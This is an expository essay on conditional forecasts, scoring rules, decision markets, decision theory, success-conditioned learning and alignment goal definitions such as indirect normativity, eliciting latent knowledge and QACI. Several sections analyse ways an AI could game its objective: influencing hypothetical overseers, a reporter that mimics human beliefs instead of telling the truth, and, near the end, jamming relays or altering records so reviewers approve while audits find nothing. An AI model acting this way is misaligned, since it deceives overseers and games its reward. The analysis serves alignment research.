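Changing the question can sometimes remove the loop between a forecast and the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of forecasting COVID-19 cases. If a forecast of many cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, so cases rise, then either forecast will be wrong. But the forecaster can instead predict cases with distancing and cases without it. These two predictions stay correct whatever the government does, provided that the forecast affects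 cases only through the government's decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the number of cases.

The forecaster may still have a reason to lie. Suppose one policy has a certain outcome and the other's outcome is a coin toss. With a squared-error score, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0 if the government picks the first policy and 0.25 if it picks the second, so the forecaster gains by making the second look bad. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules generally fail in such cases, and they offer alternatives that work under extra assumptions.

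*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two predictors compete instead, with each one's gain equal to the other's loss. Steering the government toward the predictable policy would make both more accurate, so neither would gain an advantage. In a toy environment, predictors trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes. When predictors had already learned to do so, competition eliminated the behavior faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive did.

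## When the condition is the system's own action or success

An agent that compares five plans will carry out only one. To rank the other four, it has to suppose that it takes actions it won't take, so even an agent with an ordinary goal needs a rule for reasoning from false suppositions. Here the condition is the agent's own behavior, and some training methods also condition on its success.

### Two formulas for the value of an action

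*Evidential decision theory* ranks an action a by how good we would expect the outcome to be if we learned that the agent had taken it:

E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the value of each. *Causal decision theory* treats the action as an intervention:

E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The evidential and causal formulas disagree when an action is a sign of something it doesn't cause. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the box if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. The evidential formula gives $990,000 for taking the closed box alone and $11,000 for taking both. Under the causal formula, taking both is always worth $1,000 more, because the choice can't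 affect what is already in the box.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* considers the idea that the two theories would agree for an ideal agent. If the agent could condition on everything that influences its decision, it would learn nothing more about the world from the decision itself. But most agents can't observe all of those influences.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

The evidential formula divides by P(a). If the reservoir system is certain that it will hold the water, releasing it has probability zero, and the expected verdict for releasing is 0/0. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains how an agent might become certain of its own action. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own source code also knows what it will do. Treating conditional probability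 as basic, instead of defining it by division, would allow a value for releasing the water but would not determine that value.

An agent that relies on proofs avoids the division but can fail in a stranger way. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The agent and its environment are both computer programs, and the environment pays whatever amount the agent picks. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount, taking the $10 leads to another, and the first amount is larger. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

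We would expect the search to fail. But let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In formal logic, an "if" sentence whose first part is false counts as true whatever follows, so the second half of S is true as well.
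4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this too, by going through the same steps.
5. Löb's theorem says that whenever we can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", we can prove S itself. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The reasoning is circular. The agent turns down the $10 because of a proof that the $10 would bring it nothing, and that proof works only because the agent turns down the $10. Further thought won't correct the mistake, since the statement it proved is true. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, regardless of what the untaken action would have led to.

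The agent could instead search the shortest proofs first and act on the first comparison it finds. It would take the $10, because the direct calculation is very short. However, we can rewrite the environment so that it pays the same amounts but is harder to predict. This lengthens the direct calculation but leaves the misleading proof about as short as before. *Embedded Agency* uses the problem as evidence that nobody has a satisfactory definition of what an untaken action would lead to, not as a prediction that intelligent machines will lose money this way.

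### Acting at random now and then

No agent can be completely sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty removes the 0/0, but it doesn't make the answer sensible. Suppose that releasing the water today would score 80 and holding it would score 60. The system is sure it will hold the water unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, a one-in-a-million event. A damaged system would open every gate in the dam and score 0. Because the system releases water only when it is damaged, the expected verdict given a release is 0, so it holds the water. This is the earlier problem of rare events, with a malfunction in place of the intruder.

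Under *ε-exploration*, the agent deliberately takes each action at random with some small probability ε. The expected verdict given a release is then

80 × ε / (ε + 0.000001)

which is above 60 once ε is more than 3 in a million. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, it is 79.2. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about ordinary decisions. *Embedded Agency* suggests the rule that an agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

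But an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken on purpose. In the survey's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing an anomaly. The agent then has evidence that stealing is profitable, even though an agent that stole as a matter of policy would never get the job.

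The evidential formula can also give a misleading answer when a system explores. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes two equally common types of robot, one that values smoking at 10 and one that values it at −1. A hunter has a list of the first type and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots compare actions using their own values, but they can't tell by introspection which type they are.

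A reader calculated that robots of the second type smoke only by random exploration and that the smoke-lovers end up smoking just 1.5 times as often. At this point 60% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, so a smoke-lover expects −50 whether or not it smokes. But smoking has no effect on the hunter, and the causal formula gives −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so the evidential robots usually lose 10 points by abstaining. Another reader blames the robots' odd design, in which they apply values that they don't know they have, and gives different payoffs for which the causal formula seems to do worse. The example is therefore weak evidence against evidential decision theory in general, but it shows that exploration doesn't make a correlation causal.

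### Supposing that a program gives a different output

An intervention also avoids the 0/0. If we set the agent's action to "take the $10", the agent gets $10. But a program's output is a mathematical fact, and copies of the program may be running elsewhere. If two copies play a game against each other, intervening on one copy's move leaves the other's unchanged, even though identical programs with the same input always make the same move.

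A *logical counterfactual* describes what would follow if a program gave an output that it provably doesn't give. The closest-world reading doesn't help, because there is no possible world in which the program gives that output. *Embedded Agency* lists the definition of such counterfactuals as an open problem. An agent should presumably treat an exact copy of itself as under its control and a merely similar program as less so, but nobody has a formula for how much less.

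The problem looks easy from outside because we can put a different agent into the five-and-ten problem and see that it earns $10. This substitution relies on dividing the world into an agent and everything else, a division the agent can't observe from within.

### Rewarding forecasts about options nobody takes

The same gap appears when one person forecasts and another decides. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the better forecast. The current forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will pay the expert based on how much they improve the forecast for the project it chooses, as measured by a squared-error score.

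If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind. The expert has not improved the wind forecast, so the expected payment is zero. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert's correction to the solar forecast earns an expected payment of 2/9. The expert therefore gains by steering the company to the worse project, and the false wind forecast is never tested because the company did not choose wind.

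Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first made this point in 2010, and showed that no scoring rule can make honesty the only best policy if the forecasts fully determine the choice. Chen and colleagues give a short proof of a version for markets. They consider two experts whose beliefs differ only about an option that the company will certainly not choose. Any given report has the same expected score for both experts, so the same report is best for both, even though it can't be honest for both. To reward honesty strictly, the company therefore has to give every option a positive probability of being chosen.

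It also has to correct for how often it chooses each one. If the company chooses an option with probability p, it multiplies the score for that option by 1/p. The expected contribution is then p × (score/p), which is just the score, so the expert can't gain by changing the probabilities. In the example, the expected payments are:

| Expert's report | Company always takes the better forecast | Company randomizes and weights by 1/p |
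|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.22 |
| False claim that wind can't make a profit | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who grades only one exam question per student. If every question might be graded, and those less likely to be graded count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

The company can choose its favorite project with a probability as close to 1 as it likes. But if it chooses the other project 1% of the time, it must multiply the forecaster's score by 100 in those cases, and it must actually make the bad investment when that project is drawn. A dam operator might reasonably refuse to open the floodgates on one day in 10,000 to give a forecaster an incentive to be honest.

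The company could instead ask for a recommendation and follow it. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that it can then strictly reward only a good recommendation and an honest estimate of the recommended project's expected value, not the rest of the forecast. An expert rewarded simply for accuracy would recommend whatever is easiest to predict, just as a forecaster could gain by steering a government toward the more predictable policy.

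The rules that achieve this amount to selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 per point of the project's final value, and the price rises steadily from zero as the expert buys more. An expert who expects 60 points keeps buying until the price reaches $60, which reveals the estimate. Shares in a better project are more profitable, so the expert also wants to recommend the best one. With several experts, nobody may bet against the project, since they could then profit from its failure.

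Boeken and colleagues also get an honest forecast for the chosen option, by assuming the company knows that any two options differ in expected value by at least some minimum amount. The company can then pay the expert the value achieved plus a bonus for accuracy that is always smaller than this minimum. The bonus rewards an honest forecast but is too small to change the recommendation. Forecasts for the other options still go unrewarded.

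Other schemes score the forecast on something that the decision doesn't control. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats several of them as interchangeable parts of a larger design:

- In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the decision maker has private information about each option, and the experts have to predict that information. It exists for every option, so the decision maker can always take the best one. The method works only as far as the private information is related to the real outcome.
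- *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that competition between two experts can give both a strict reason to be honest about every option, even when the decision maker always takes the best. The rule that achieves this looks for disagreement between the experts. It lacks a safeguard of the paper's simpler rules, under which a slightly noisy forecast still leads to a nearly optimal choice.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) tests the decision maker rather than a forecaster. It constructs a score under which a well-informed decision maker's optimal strategy reveals the best option, but under that strategy the decision maker picks the best option least often.

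### Whether conditional markets estimate effects

In a *decision market*, traders bet on what will happen if somebody makes a certain decision, and the market refunds their bets if nobody does. The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed using such markets to choose policies, a system called futarchy. In June 2025, the blogger dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices estimate P(A | B), but a decision maker needs P(A | do(B)).

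Suppose traders think firing Elon Musk would slightly raise Tesla's share price, but have also heard a rumor that the chair of the board hates Musk enough to wreck the company. Firing Musk would make the rumor more credible, so the price conditional on a firing may be lower than the price conditional on keeping him.

Dynomight argues that letting the market decide doesn't remove the problem. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's heads. Contracts pay $1 for heads, and the market flips the coin whose contracts cost more and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice. But if traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, its contracts are nearly risk-free. They pay $1 if the coin always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, their price collapses and buyers get their money back.

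A user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market and promised to reveal the truth about coin B a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed coin B to 90%. The market could still choose well, because the truth came out in time. So dynomight proposed a version in which, each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the truth comes out. If the market flips coin B unless traders have learned that it always lands tails, the break-even price x of a contract satisfies

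x = 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5 × x

because the contract pays $1 if the coin always lands heads, and brings a refund if it always lands tails and the truth comes out first. The solution is about 74 cents, so half of the time the market flips coin B without knowing which kind it is. The same reasoning gives about 62 cents for a trick coin with only a 45% chance of being the heads kind, which still beats coin A.

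Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can make every trader bid their true belief. Payouts can't depend on what would have happened in the cases where the bets are cancelled, so two traders who disagree only about those cases will bid the same. Chen and colleagues use much the same argument.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased, but attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price and before somebody decides. To avoid this, the organizers can announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand and let insiders trade. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can run a new market at each possible time, with "wait" as one of the options.

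In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise adopt. A reader asks whether the bets would then have to be conditional on a *random* rejection. A clean estimate would require this, because ordinary rejections carry information about why the market rejected the change. Hanson acknowledges that the estimates for adopted changes could remain biased.

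Hanson and Dynomight disagree less about the mathematics than about how often the bad order of events will occur. Hanson's condition resembles the one for an ideal agent, in that learning of the decision adds nothing if the prices already reflect everything that influences the decision. Dynomight is right that conditional prices don't estimate effects in general, but good timing can remove much of the bias, as Hanson argues. There is little evidence about how well organizers could manage the timing in practice. In a later Manifold experiment, markets chose the moves in a rock-paper-scissors match and won 4–3, but a random player would win such a match about half the time.

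### Imitating the runs that went well

Some learning methods condition on success directly. The *Decision Transformer*, introduced in 2021, is a neural network that learns from records of past behavior in which every step carries a label giving the total reward still to come. To use it, somebody asks for a high total, and the network chooses actions that tended to come before such totals. In the simplest case, with one action and one result, it follows

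P(a | success) = P(a) × P(success | a) / P(success)

Suppose one action always earns 2 points, while a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 5, for an average of −3.5. If we ask for 10 points, the network will always gamble, because only the gamble has ever earned 10. It correctly infers which action must have preceded a score of 10, but it will usually lose 5. The agent with the lottery ticket had to build a machine to get credit for its luck, but this method gives that credit automatically.

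*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts two results from 2022 that made this limit clear. Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba showed that in a simple gambling task, a Decision Transformer asked for high returns picks risky gambles over the best action, which is safe, even with unlimited data. They also ran tests on Connect Four against a partly random opponent and on the puzzle game 2048. Their remedy was to group past runs in a way that doesn't depend on luck and label each run with its group's average. In our example, every gamble would be labeled −3.5 and every safe run 2, so asking for the highest label would lead to the safe action.

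David Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the original method finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behavior, and each return corresponds to a single best action. These conditions are stricter than those for standard methods that estimate the value of each action.

Later work has asked a more modest question. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies the method as a way to improve on existing behavior instead of a way to find the best policy. In the one-step case, we can see why it helps. Let p(a) be the chance of success after action a, and let m be the average of these chances under the old behavior. After conditioning on success, the new success rate is

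m + Var(p) / m

where Var(p) is the variance of p(a) under the old behavior. A variance is never negative, so the success rate can't fall. It rises most when the actions differ widely in how often they succeed.

This guarantee covers only the event we called success. If the old behavior gambled half the time and success means earning 10 points, conditioning raises the success rate from 5% to 10% but lowers the average score from −0.75 to −3.5. If success means earning at least 2 points, the share of gambles falls from 50% to about 9%, and the average score rises to 1.5. A second round reduces the share of gambles to 1%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) examines where such repetition leads. In this example, the outcome depends on the threshold. If we raise it from 2 points to 3, only the gamble can succeed, and a single round produces a system that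 always gambles.

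## Two complete goal definitions and the conditionals inside them

A goal that depends on a person's hypothetical answer usually contains several suppositions, and designers can easily overlook some of them. Two proposals are detailed enough for us to check each supposition: Christiano's 2012 formalization of indirect normativity, and QACI, which Leake and Persson of the AI alignment group Orthogonal set out as a series of formulas in 2023.

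### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano's definition combines H, a mathematical description of one particular person, with T, a simple environment in which that person can use a computer with unlimited time and memory. The person can use it to make a pleasant place to live, create a community of colleagues and think about ethics for as long as they like. They eventually output a number, U, and the AI's goal is to make U as large as possible. The AI only has to reason about the likely result of this process, not run it, much as we can guess what a friend would decide after thinking something over.

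Christiano believed this was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

Like a probabilistic program, the process might never finish. If the person accidentally starts a program that never ends, U has no value. Christiano suggested a safeguard that lets the person try anything that takes less than, say, a million years. But the person also needs to run programs of any length, so the halting problem prevents a complete solution.

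### Picking out a person by conditioning

Nobody can write out a human brain as a formula. The definition instead contains recordings of the person, such as brain scans, and picks out H as whatever best explains them. In simplified form, we start with the universal prior, in which a program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, and keep only the programs that reproduce the recordings D. The probability that the person responds to a new input x with y is then

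P(y | x, D) = W(D and y) / W(D)

where W(D) is the total weight of the programs that reproduce D, and W(D and y) is the total weight of those that also respond to x with y. This is ordinary conditioning on an event with positive probability, so the ratio formula gives one answer.

However, no recording shows how a person responds to anything like the input that matters, an infinitely powerful computer. Suppose one program describes the person faithfully, and a second program, 3 bits longer, behaves identically on every recorded input but responds differently to such a computer. The second program has 1/8 of the first's weight, so if there are no others, it has 1/9 of the total weight, or about 11%. Ten more years of ordinary recordings would leave it at 11%, because both programs predict them equally well.

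Christiano has argued that the fragility of minds makes it easier to specify a person precisely. A slightly wrong model of a person soon makes bad predictions, so observations rule it out. This is a good reply to worries about models that go wrong in everyday life, but not to the worry about a model that goes wrong only in T.

The shortest explanation of the recordings may not be a model of a person. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) warned that if the universe has a short description, the best specification of someone's behavior may essentially be that description. He also warned that simulators with far greater resources could control what the recordings show, an early form of the malign prior argument.

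Even an accurate simulation of the universe has no slot for a new input, because the simulated person sees only what is in the simulated universe. To put the person in T, we have to decide which part of the universe counts as their input and overwrite it. This is an intervention, and its result depends on which part we choose.

### Whether the AI can influence the person

The definition contains one more supposition, that the people in T work out what the AI does and take it into account. Otherwise U couldn't depend on what the AI does, because U is a single number and its definition doesn't mention the AI or any action. Christiano intended the people in T to be able to do this. They could simulate the AI, watch it reason about them, and then decide what number to return.

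To compare two actions, the AI therefore has to suppose in turn that its own program outputs each one, and work out what U would be. At least one of these suppositions is provably false, so the AI needs a logical counterfactual.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of alignment proposals, worried that the AI in this arrangement might use its influence to make the hypothetical person output a definition of utility that is easy to maximize. Wei Dai at first considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

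Vladimir Nesov replied that the AI doesn't control people who don't listen to it. He argued that the people in T should take no input from the AI and shouldn't run it inside their environment, for the same reason they shouldn't run any other dangerous AI there. Wei Dai agreed that they shouldn't run it, but thought they might choose to relax the rule once they understood enough theory to do so safely.

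Complete isolation would also make the goal useless, because if the people in T never considered what the AI does, U would be the same whatever it did. Nesov's answer was that the AI must be able to affect the *value* of U but not the people who write its *definition*.

For example, the people in T could first write a rule that returns 1 if the AI holds the reservoir's water and 0 if it releases it, and then have a simple program check what the AI does. The AI could get a 1 only by holding the water. If they instead read the AI's reasoning before deciding what to return, the AI could include an argument meant to persuade them, which would bring back the flattering reports that the dropped-report example was supposed to eliminate. The separation therefore seems sound, but it works only if these hypothetical people stick to it, and nobody supervises them.

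### Doubts about the hypothetical person

Other readers doubted that the person would give a useful answer. One compared the setup to being kidnapped and put in a box for life to answer a moral question, and expected resentment or mental illness. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited resources to make life pleasant. But someone with those resources might be tempted to put the question off forever, and small early choices about the environment could affect every later choice.

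Christiano added that anyone who found themselves with an infinitely powerful computer would realize they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their views on how much hypothetical people matter. Wei Dai raised the related possibility that our real values are largely selfish, in which case the people in T might direct the AI to benefit themselves instead of us.

An AI might also be unable to use the definition, however precise it is. One critic imagined replacing the recordings with a *cryptographic hash* (a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original) and an instruction to search all possible recordings for the one that matches. U would be the same number. We could still say that U is probably low if the AI tortures people, because we know whom the recordings describe. But an AI that had only the definition couldn't work that out.

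Christiano answered that the AI could use the models people already have of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that an AI without a usable model of people would know what to ask. The example shows that a definition can determine an answer without making it possible to find, though it doesn't show that an AI would fail with the original recordings.

### Defining utility by easier questions

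Christiano later proposed a definition that uses questions an AI should find easier to answer. It came out of work on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows.

In this version, we ask a person today which of their possible near-future selves they would trust to decide for them, such as a self who has spent some time learning while an AI kept them safe. They don't have to judge the far future themselves. The chosen self answers the same question about a slightly later self, and so on. After many steps, the delegates understand enough to judge the distant consequences of an action, and their judgments define the action's utility.

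Christiano argued that an AI should be able to answer these questions because they require only easy predictions about people, and predictions about the future that any AI capable of gaining power would need to make anyway. The people are also meant to resemble those who will really exist, since he worried that very alien people would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. Ideally, the people can't tell that anybody is consulting them hypothetically.

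A reader objected that the chain could still lead to a very unlikely future. The probabilities of the steps multiply, as they do when a predictor's output becomes its next prompt. Christiano hoped to avoid such a future by delegating only to people much like those who will actually live in the world the AI brings about.

A subtler problem arises when people find out that something went wrong earlier. The AI is supposed to consider such a future, see that it can't give the people there what they want, and choose a different one. But people who understood this would know that an honest complaint might prevent their own future from happening, so they might claim to be satisfied. Christiano granted that the strong form of the idea probably can't work for this reason, and said it wasn't clear how to deal with the problem.

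The definition also needs an AI that answers honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses an imaginary world based on the Game of Life to explain why training on correct answers may not be enough. People there see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they infer from these counts which objects are present. An AI models every cell. We want to train a *reporter*, a program that uses the AI's model to answer questions about the objects.

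An honest reporter looks for the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. A *human simulator* works out what people would see and reports what they would conclude. The two give the same answers whenever people's conclusions are right, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. As objects get bigger, the patterns the honest reporter has to store grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. The human simulator can therefore be the simpler program, and training may favor it.

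In the reservoir example, the two reporters would disagree if somebody had tampered with the rain gauges. The honest one would report the actual rainfall, and the human simulator would report whatever the gauges led people to believe. The rival model of H poses the same problem, except that here the wrong program may be shorter than the right one.

Christiano described the exercise mainly as a way to clarify what answers such research has to produce. *Eliciting latent knowledge* focuses on narrow questions, such as whether a sensor has failed, and proposes no complete solution. For practical use, it suggests training many different reporters and treating an action as suspicious if any of them reports tampering. This might work in straightforward cases, but it would almost certainly fail for large models that have learned to run internal searches.

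### How QACI changes a stored question

QACI deals directly with the missing slot for a new input. Instead of isolating a person from the universe, it looks for a computer file in a model of the universe, changes the file, and sees what happens next. The definition works as follows:

1. Consider every possible universe, with more weight on those that have simpler descriptions.
2. Look in each one for two large collections of data, one made before the question file and the other made after it but before the AI starts. They might include the AI's own code, much of the internet and a copy of a language model.
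3. Look for the question file at some moment before the later collection exists.
4. Replace the question with another of exactly the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions" followed by zeros.
5. Look in the future of the altered world for an answer file.
6. Read the answer as a formula that gives every possible action a score, and combine the scores from all the ways of carrying out the earlier steps.

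The AI then tries to pick an action with a high combined score. The "interval" in the proposal's name is the time someone in the altered world has to think between the question and the answer.

A physical description of the world has no labels identifying files, so each search uses a pair of programs. A *decoder* splits a complete state of the world into the file's contents and a remainder containing everything else. A *re-encoder* puts the two back together. To change the question, we decode the world, replace the file's contents, and re-encode the new contents with the same remainder.

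Infinitely many pairs of programs can find a given file somewhere, so Leake and Persson weight them. Longer programs get less weight, and so do slower ones, including those that become slow only after the question changes. The remainder can be as large as necessary without reducing the weight. The searches can also share information, so a description of how to read a certain laptop's memory, for example, counts only once, and each search then has to specify only a date and a range of memory.

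For each pair of programs, the definition uses only the nearest moments at which the pair works. This is meant to keep the search from finding another copy of the file that somebody creates much later.

Pairs also get more weight if the altered world shares more of its past with the original. This makes sense only because Leake and Persson assume quantum physics, in which one moment can lead to many different later states. In a deterministic universe with reversible laws, two different present states would share no past states.

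Finally, each answer has to include a *signature*, a long string of bits that a person can produce but that the AI and the decoders can't. Otherwise, a decoder could construct an "answer" from unrelated data. To construct one that includes the signature, a decoder would have to contain the whole string, which would make the decoder long, or compute it, which would make the decoder slow.

We can now classify the suppositions:

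| Step | Kind of supposition |
|---|---|
| Weighting universes by whether they contain the data and the question | Conditioning |
| Using only the nearest moments at which a pair of programs works | Closest world, with distance measured in time |
| Replacing the question and keeping the remainder | Intervention |
| Giving more weight to altered worlds with a shared past | Closest world |
| Requiring a signed answer in the altered world's future | Conditioning |

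As with any intervention, the new question doesn't need a plausible cause, but the person who opens the file still reacts to it. If they know the plan and what the real file contains, they can tell they are in an altered world, as the person in T can.

### Two decoders that agree until the question changes

Much depends on the pair of programs, as an invented example shows. Suppose the question is two bits long and the actual question is 10. A computer stores it in cells 1 and 2, and a backup program has copied it into cells 3 and 4, so the four cells read 10 10. A reviewer will open the file in cells 1 and 2 and answer whatever question is there.

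We want to know what the reviewer would answer if the question were 01. The *file pair* reads and rewrites cells 1 and 2. The *backup pair* reads and rewrites cells 3 and 4. The *matching pair* reads cells 1 and 2 but rewrites both copies.

| Programs | Question they find in the actual world | Cells after the change | Question the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| File pair | 10 | 01 10 | 01 |
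| Backup pair | 10 | 10 01 | 10 |
| Matching pair | 10 | 01 01 | 01 |

All three pairs identify the right question in the actual world. But if we use the file pair to change the question, its decoder reads 01 while the backup pair's decoder still reads 10. If we use the backup pair instead, the reviewer never sees the new question.

Suppose the file and backup pairs are equally long, the matching pair is 3 bits longer, and the other penalties are equal. Their weights are then in the ratio 8:8:1, so the file and backup pairs each have about 47% of the total and the matching pair has about 6%. Nearly half the weight is therefore on a world in which the reviewer answers the wrong question.

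Giving more weight to worlds that share more of our past doesn't obviously help. The file pair's world can split off from ours after the backup, through a last-minute change to the file, while the matching pair's world has to split off before the backup and so shares less of our past. The rule should then favor the file pair, even though a careful reviewer might notice that the file doesn't match its backup and suspect tampering. Lewis's small miracles raise the same problem, since keeping more of the past can make the present stranger.

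Conditioning on an answer can make the problem worse. Leake and Persson rescale the scores separately for each way of locating the question, so that each way's scores have the same total however rare a usable answer is. Their reason is that a correctly located question shouldn't lose weight just because its answer is hard to find.

Suppose that in the backup pair's world, the reviewer almost never writes anything that works as a scoring formula, and that in one future in a million, an intruder who has stolen the signature writes one. After rescaling, the intruder's formula gets all of the backup pair's 47%. If we instead rescaled only once, at the end, and the other two pairs always led to a usable answer, the intruder would get less than one part in a million. That would solve this problem, but it would also reduce the weight of good locations whose answers are hard to find.

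### When someone else captures the location

Leake and Persson worry that an attacker could cause this mistake deliberately by copying the data and the question so that the definition finds the copies instead of the originals. The attacker would then control the answer. The preference for nearby moments is meant to prevent this, but it applies separately to each pair of programs. If a decoder works only on the attacker's copy, the nearest moment at which it works is in the attacker's world.

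Distance in time reduces a location's weight, but slowly. In Leake and Persson's sketch of physics, the weight falls with the square of the number of steps. A copy that appears after a billion times as many steps therefore loses a factor of 10¹⁸, or about 60 bits. An attacker could make up for this by storing the files in a format whose decoder is 61 bits shorter, perhaps a very simple pattern. We can't infer from these numbers how likely an attack is, because nobody knows how long the honest decoder would have to be.

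Leake and Persson considered tying the search more closely to the AI, for example by also locating its code as it runs or the action it returns. They weren't sure this would do much about the failures that concerned them. They also considered having the answer define a utility function over whole worlds instead of a score for actions. An AI might then ignore simulations that attackers had set up, because it could influence very little in them, but it wasn't clear how to achieve this or whether it would help.

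Another kind of attacker might threaten the AI or the people who define its goal. Leake and Persson suggest combining the scores by a bargaining method, which might give threats less influence than a simple average would. Blackmail is a worry for indirect normativity in general, and one response is that it could affect any AI that reasons about other agents' commitments, however the AI gets its values. That makes blackmail a weaker reason to prefer a direct description of values, but QACI still needs a defense against it.

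Leake and Persson believed that their formulas included most of the critical details, but some parts are still only requirements. They don't name a function for generating signatures. It has to be easy enough for people to use but too hard for a superintelligent AI to compute by any method, and their example is a function that needs a quantum computer when the AI has only ordinary ones. They also have no formal way to check that a decoder isn't computing the signature itself, and they leave open how to combine the scores. Because the definition covers every possible universe, nobody can calculate the scores directly, so the AI would have to act on its best guess about them.

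## How each account holds up when an optimizer searches over it

We can compare the accounts of what it means to suppose an event by applying each to the same plans, including some that only an optimizer would be likely to find.

### Extra losses on the right days

In the dropped-report example, suppose a chip discards one report in a million at random. The reviewer answers yes or no, and approves half the time when working from the raw records. An honest plan then has a 50% chance of approval given that the report is lost, whichever account we use.

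A second plan manages the water in exactly the same way but also jams the relay on 1 day in 1,000, always when the system predicts (correctly) that the reviewer would approve. The chance of approval given a loss is now

(0.001 + 0.5 × 0.000001) / (0.001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.9995

Rejection gives the same 99.95%, because jamming caused nearly all the losses in the runs it keeps. Likelihood weighting does too, since it agrees with rejection on discrete events. At dawn, before the system has observed anything, backtracking with the redraw rule also gives 99.95%, because redrawing the background conditions from their prior leaves their overall distribution unchanged.

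If the goal instead supposes that somebody forces the loss, jamming leaves the score at 50%. The closest-world reading also gives 50% if we keep the past fixed, including whatever determines the reviewer's verdict. But if a jammed relay counts as a smaller departure from normal than a chip discarding a report, then for a day of rejection, the closest world with a loss may be one where the reviewer approves and the relay is jammed. The score could then approach 100%.

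A third plan leaves the relay alone and alters the raw records, so that the reviewer approves 99% of the time. This works under every account:

| How the goal supposes the loss | Honest plan | Plan that adds losses | Plan that alters the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of it | 50% | 99.95% | 99% |
| Rejection | 50% | 99.95% | 99% |
| Likelihood weighting | 50% | 99.95% | 99% |
| Forcing it | 50% | 50% | 99% |
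| Closest world, past kept fixed | 50% | 50% | 99% |

Any goal based on records has this weakness, but a conditional goal makes the tampering harder to catch. The system can plan to alter the records only after a loss. It would then leave them alone on 999,999 days in a million, and an auditor would almost certainly find nothing wrong, but the plan would score 99%. None of the accounts solves this problem, so the designers have to keep the records where the system can't change them.

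### A dial on the gauges

In the two-gauge example, the reviewer gives a score of 100X for releasing water, where X is the first gauge's reading, and 60 for holding it. Suppose a device displays "match" when the two readings differ by less than 0.01 × w(X), and the system can set w with a dial. As we saw earlier, the density of X given a match is proportional to w.

If w is constant, the probability of a match is about 2%, the mean of X given a match is 0.5, and releasing scores 50. If the system sets w(x) = x⁸, the device tolerates much less disagreement at low readings than at high ones. The probability of a match falls to about 1 in 450, and the mean of X given a match rises to about 0.9. Releasing then scores about 90, so the system turns the dial and opens the valves. The dial doesn't affect the rain, and releasing would still score only 50 when averaged over all days.

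A match has positive probability at either setting, so a positive probability isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Exact conditions don't prevent it either. If the device displays the difference divided by w(X), disintegrating by the displayed number and supposing it is zero also makes the density proportional to w.

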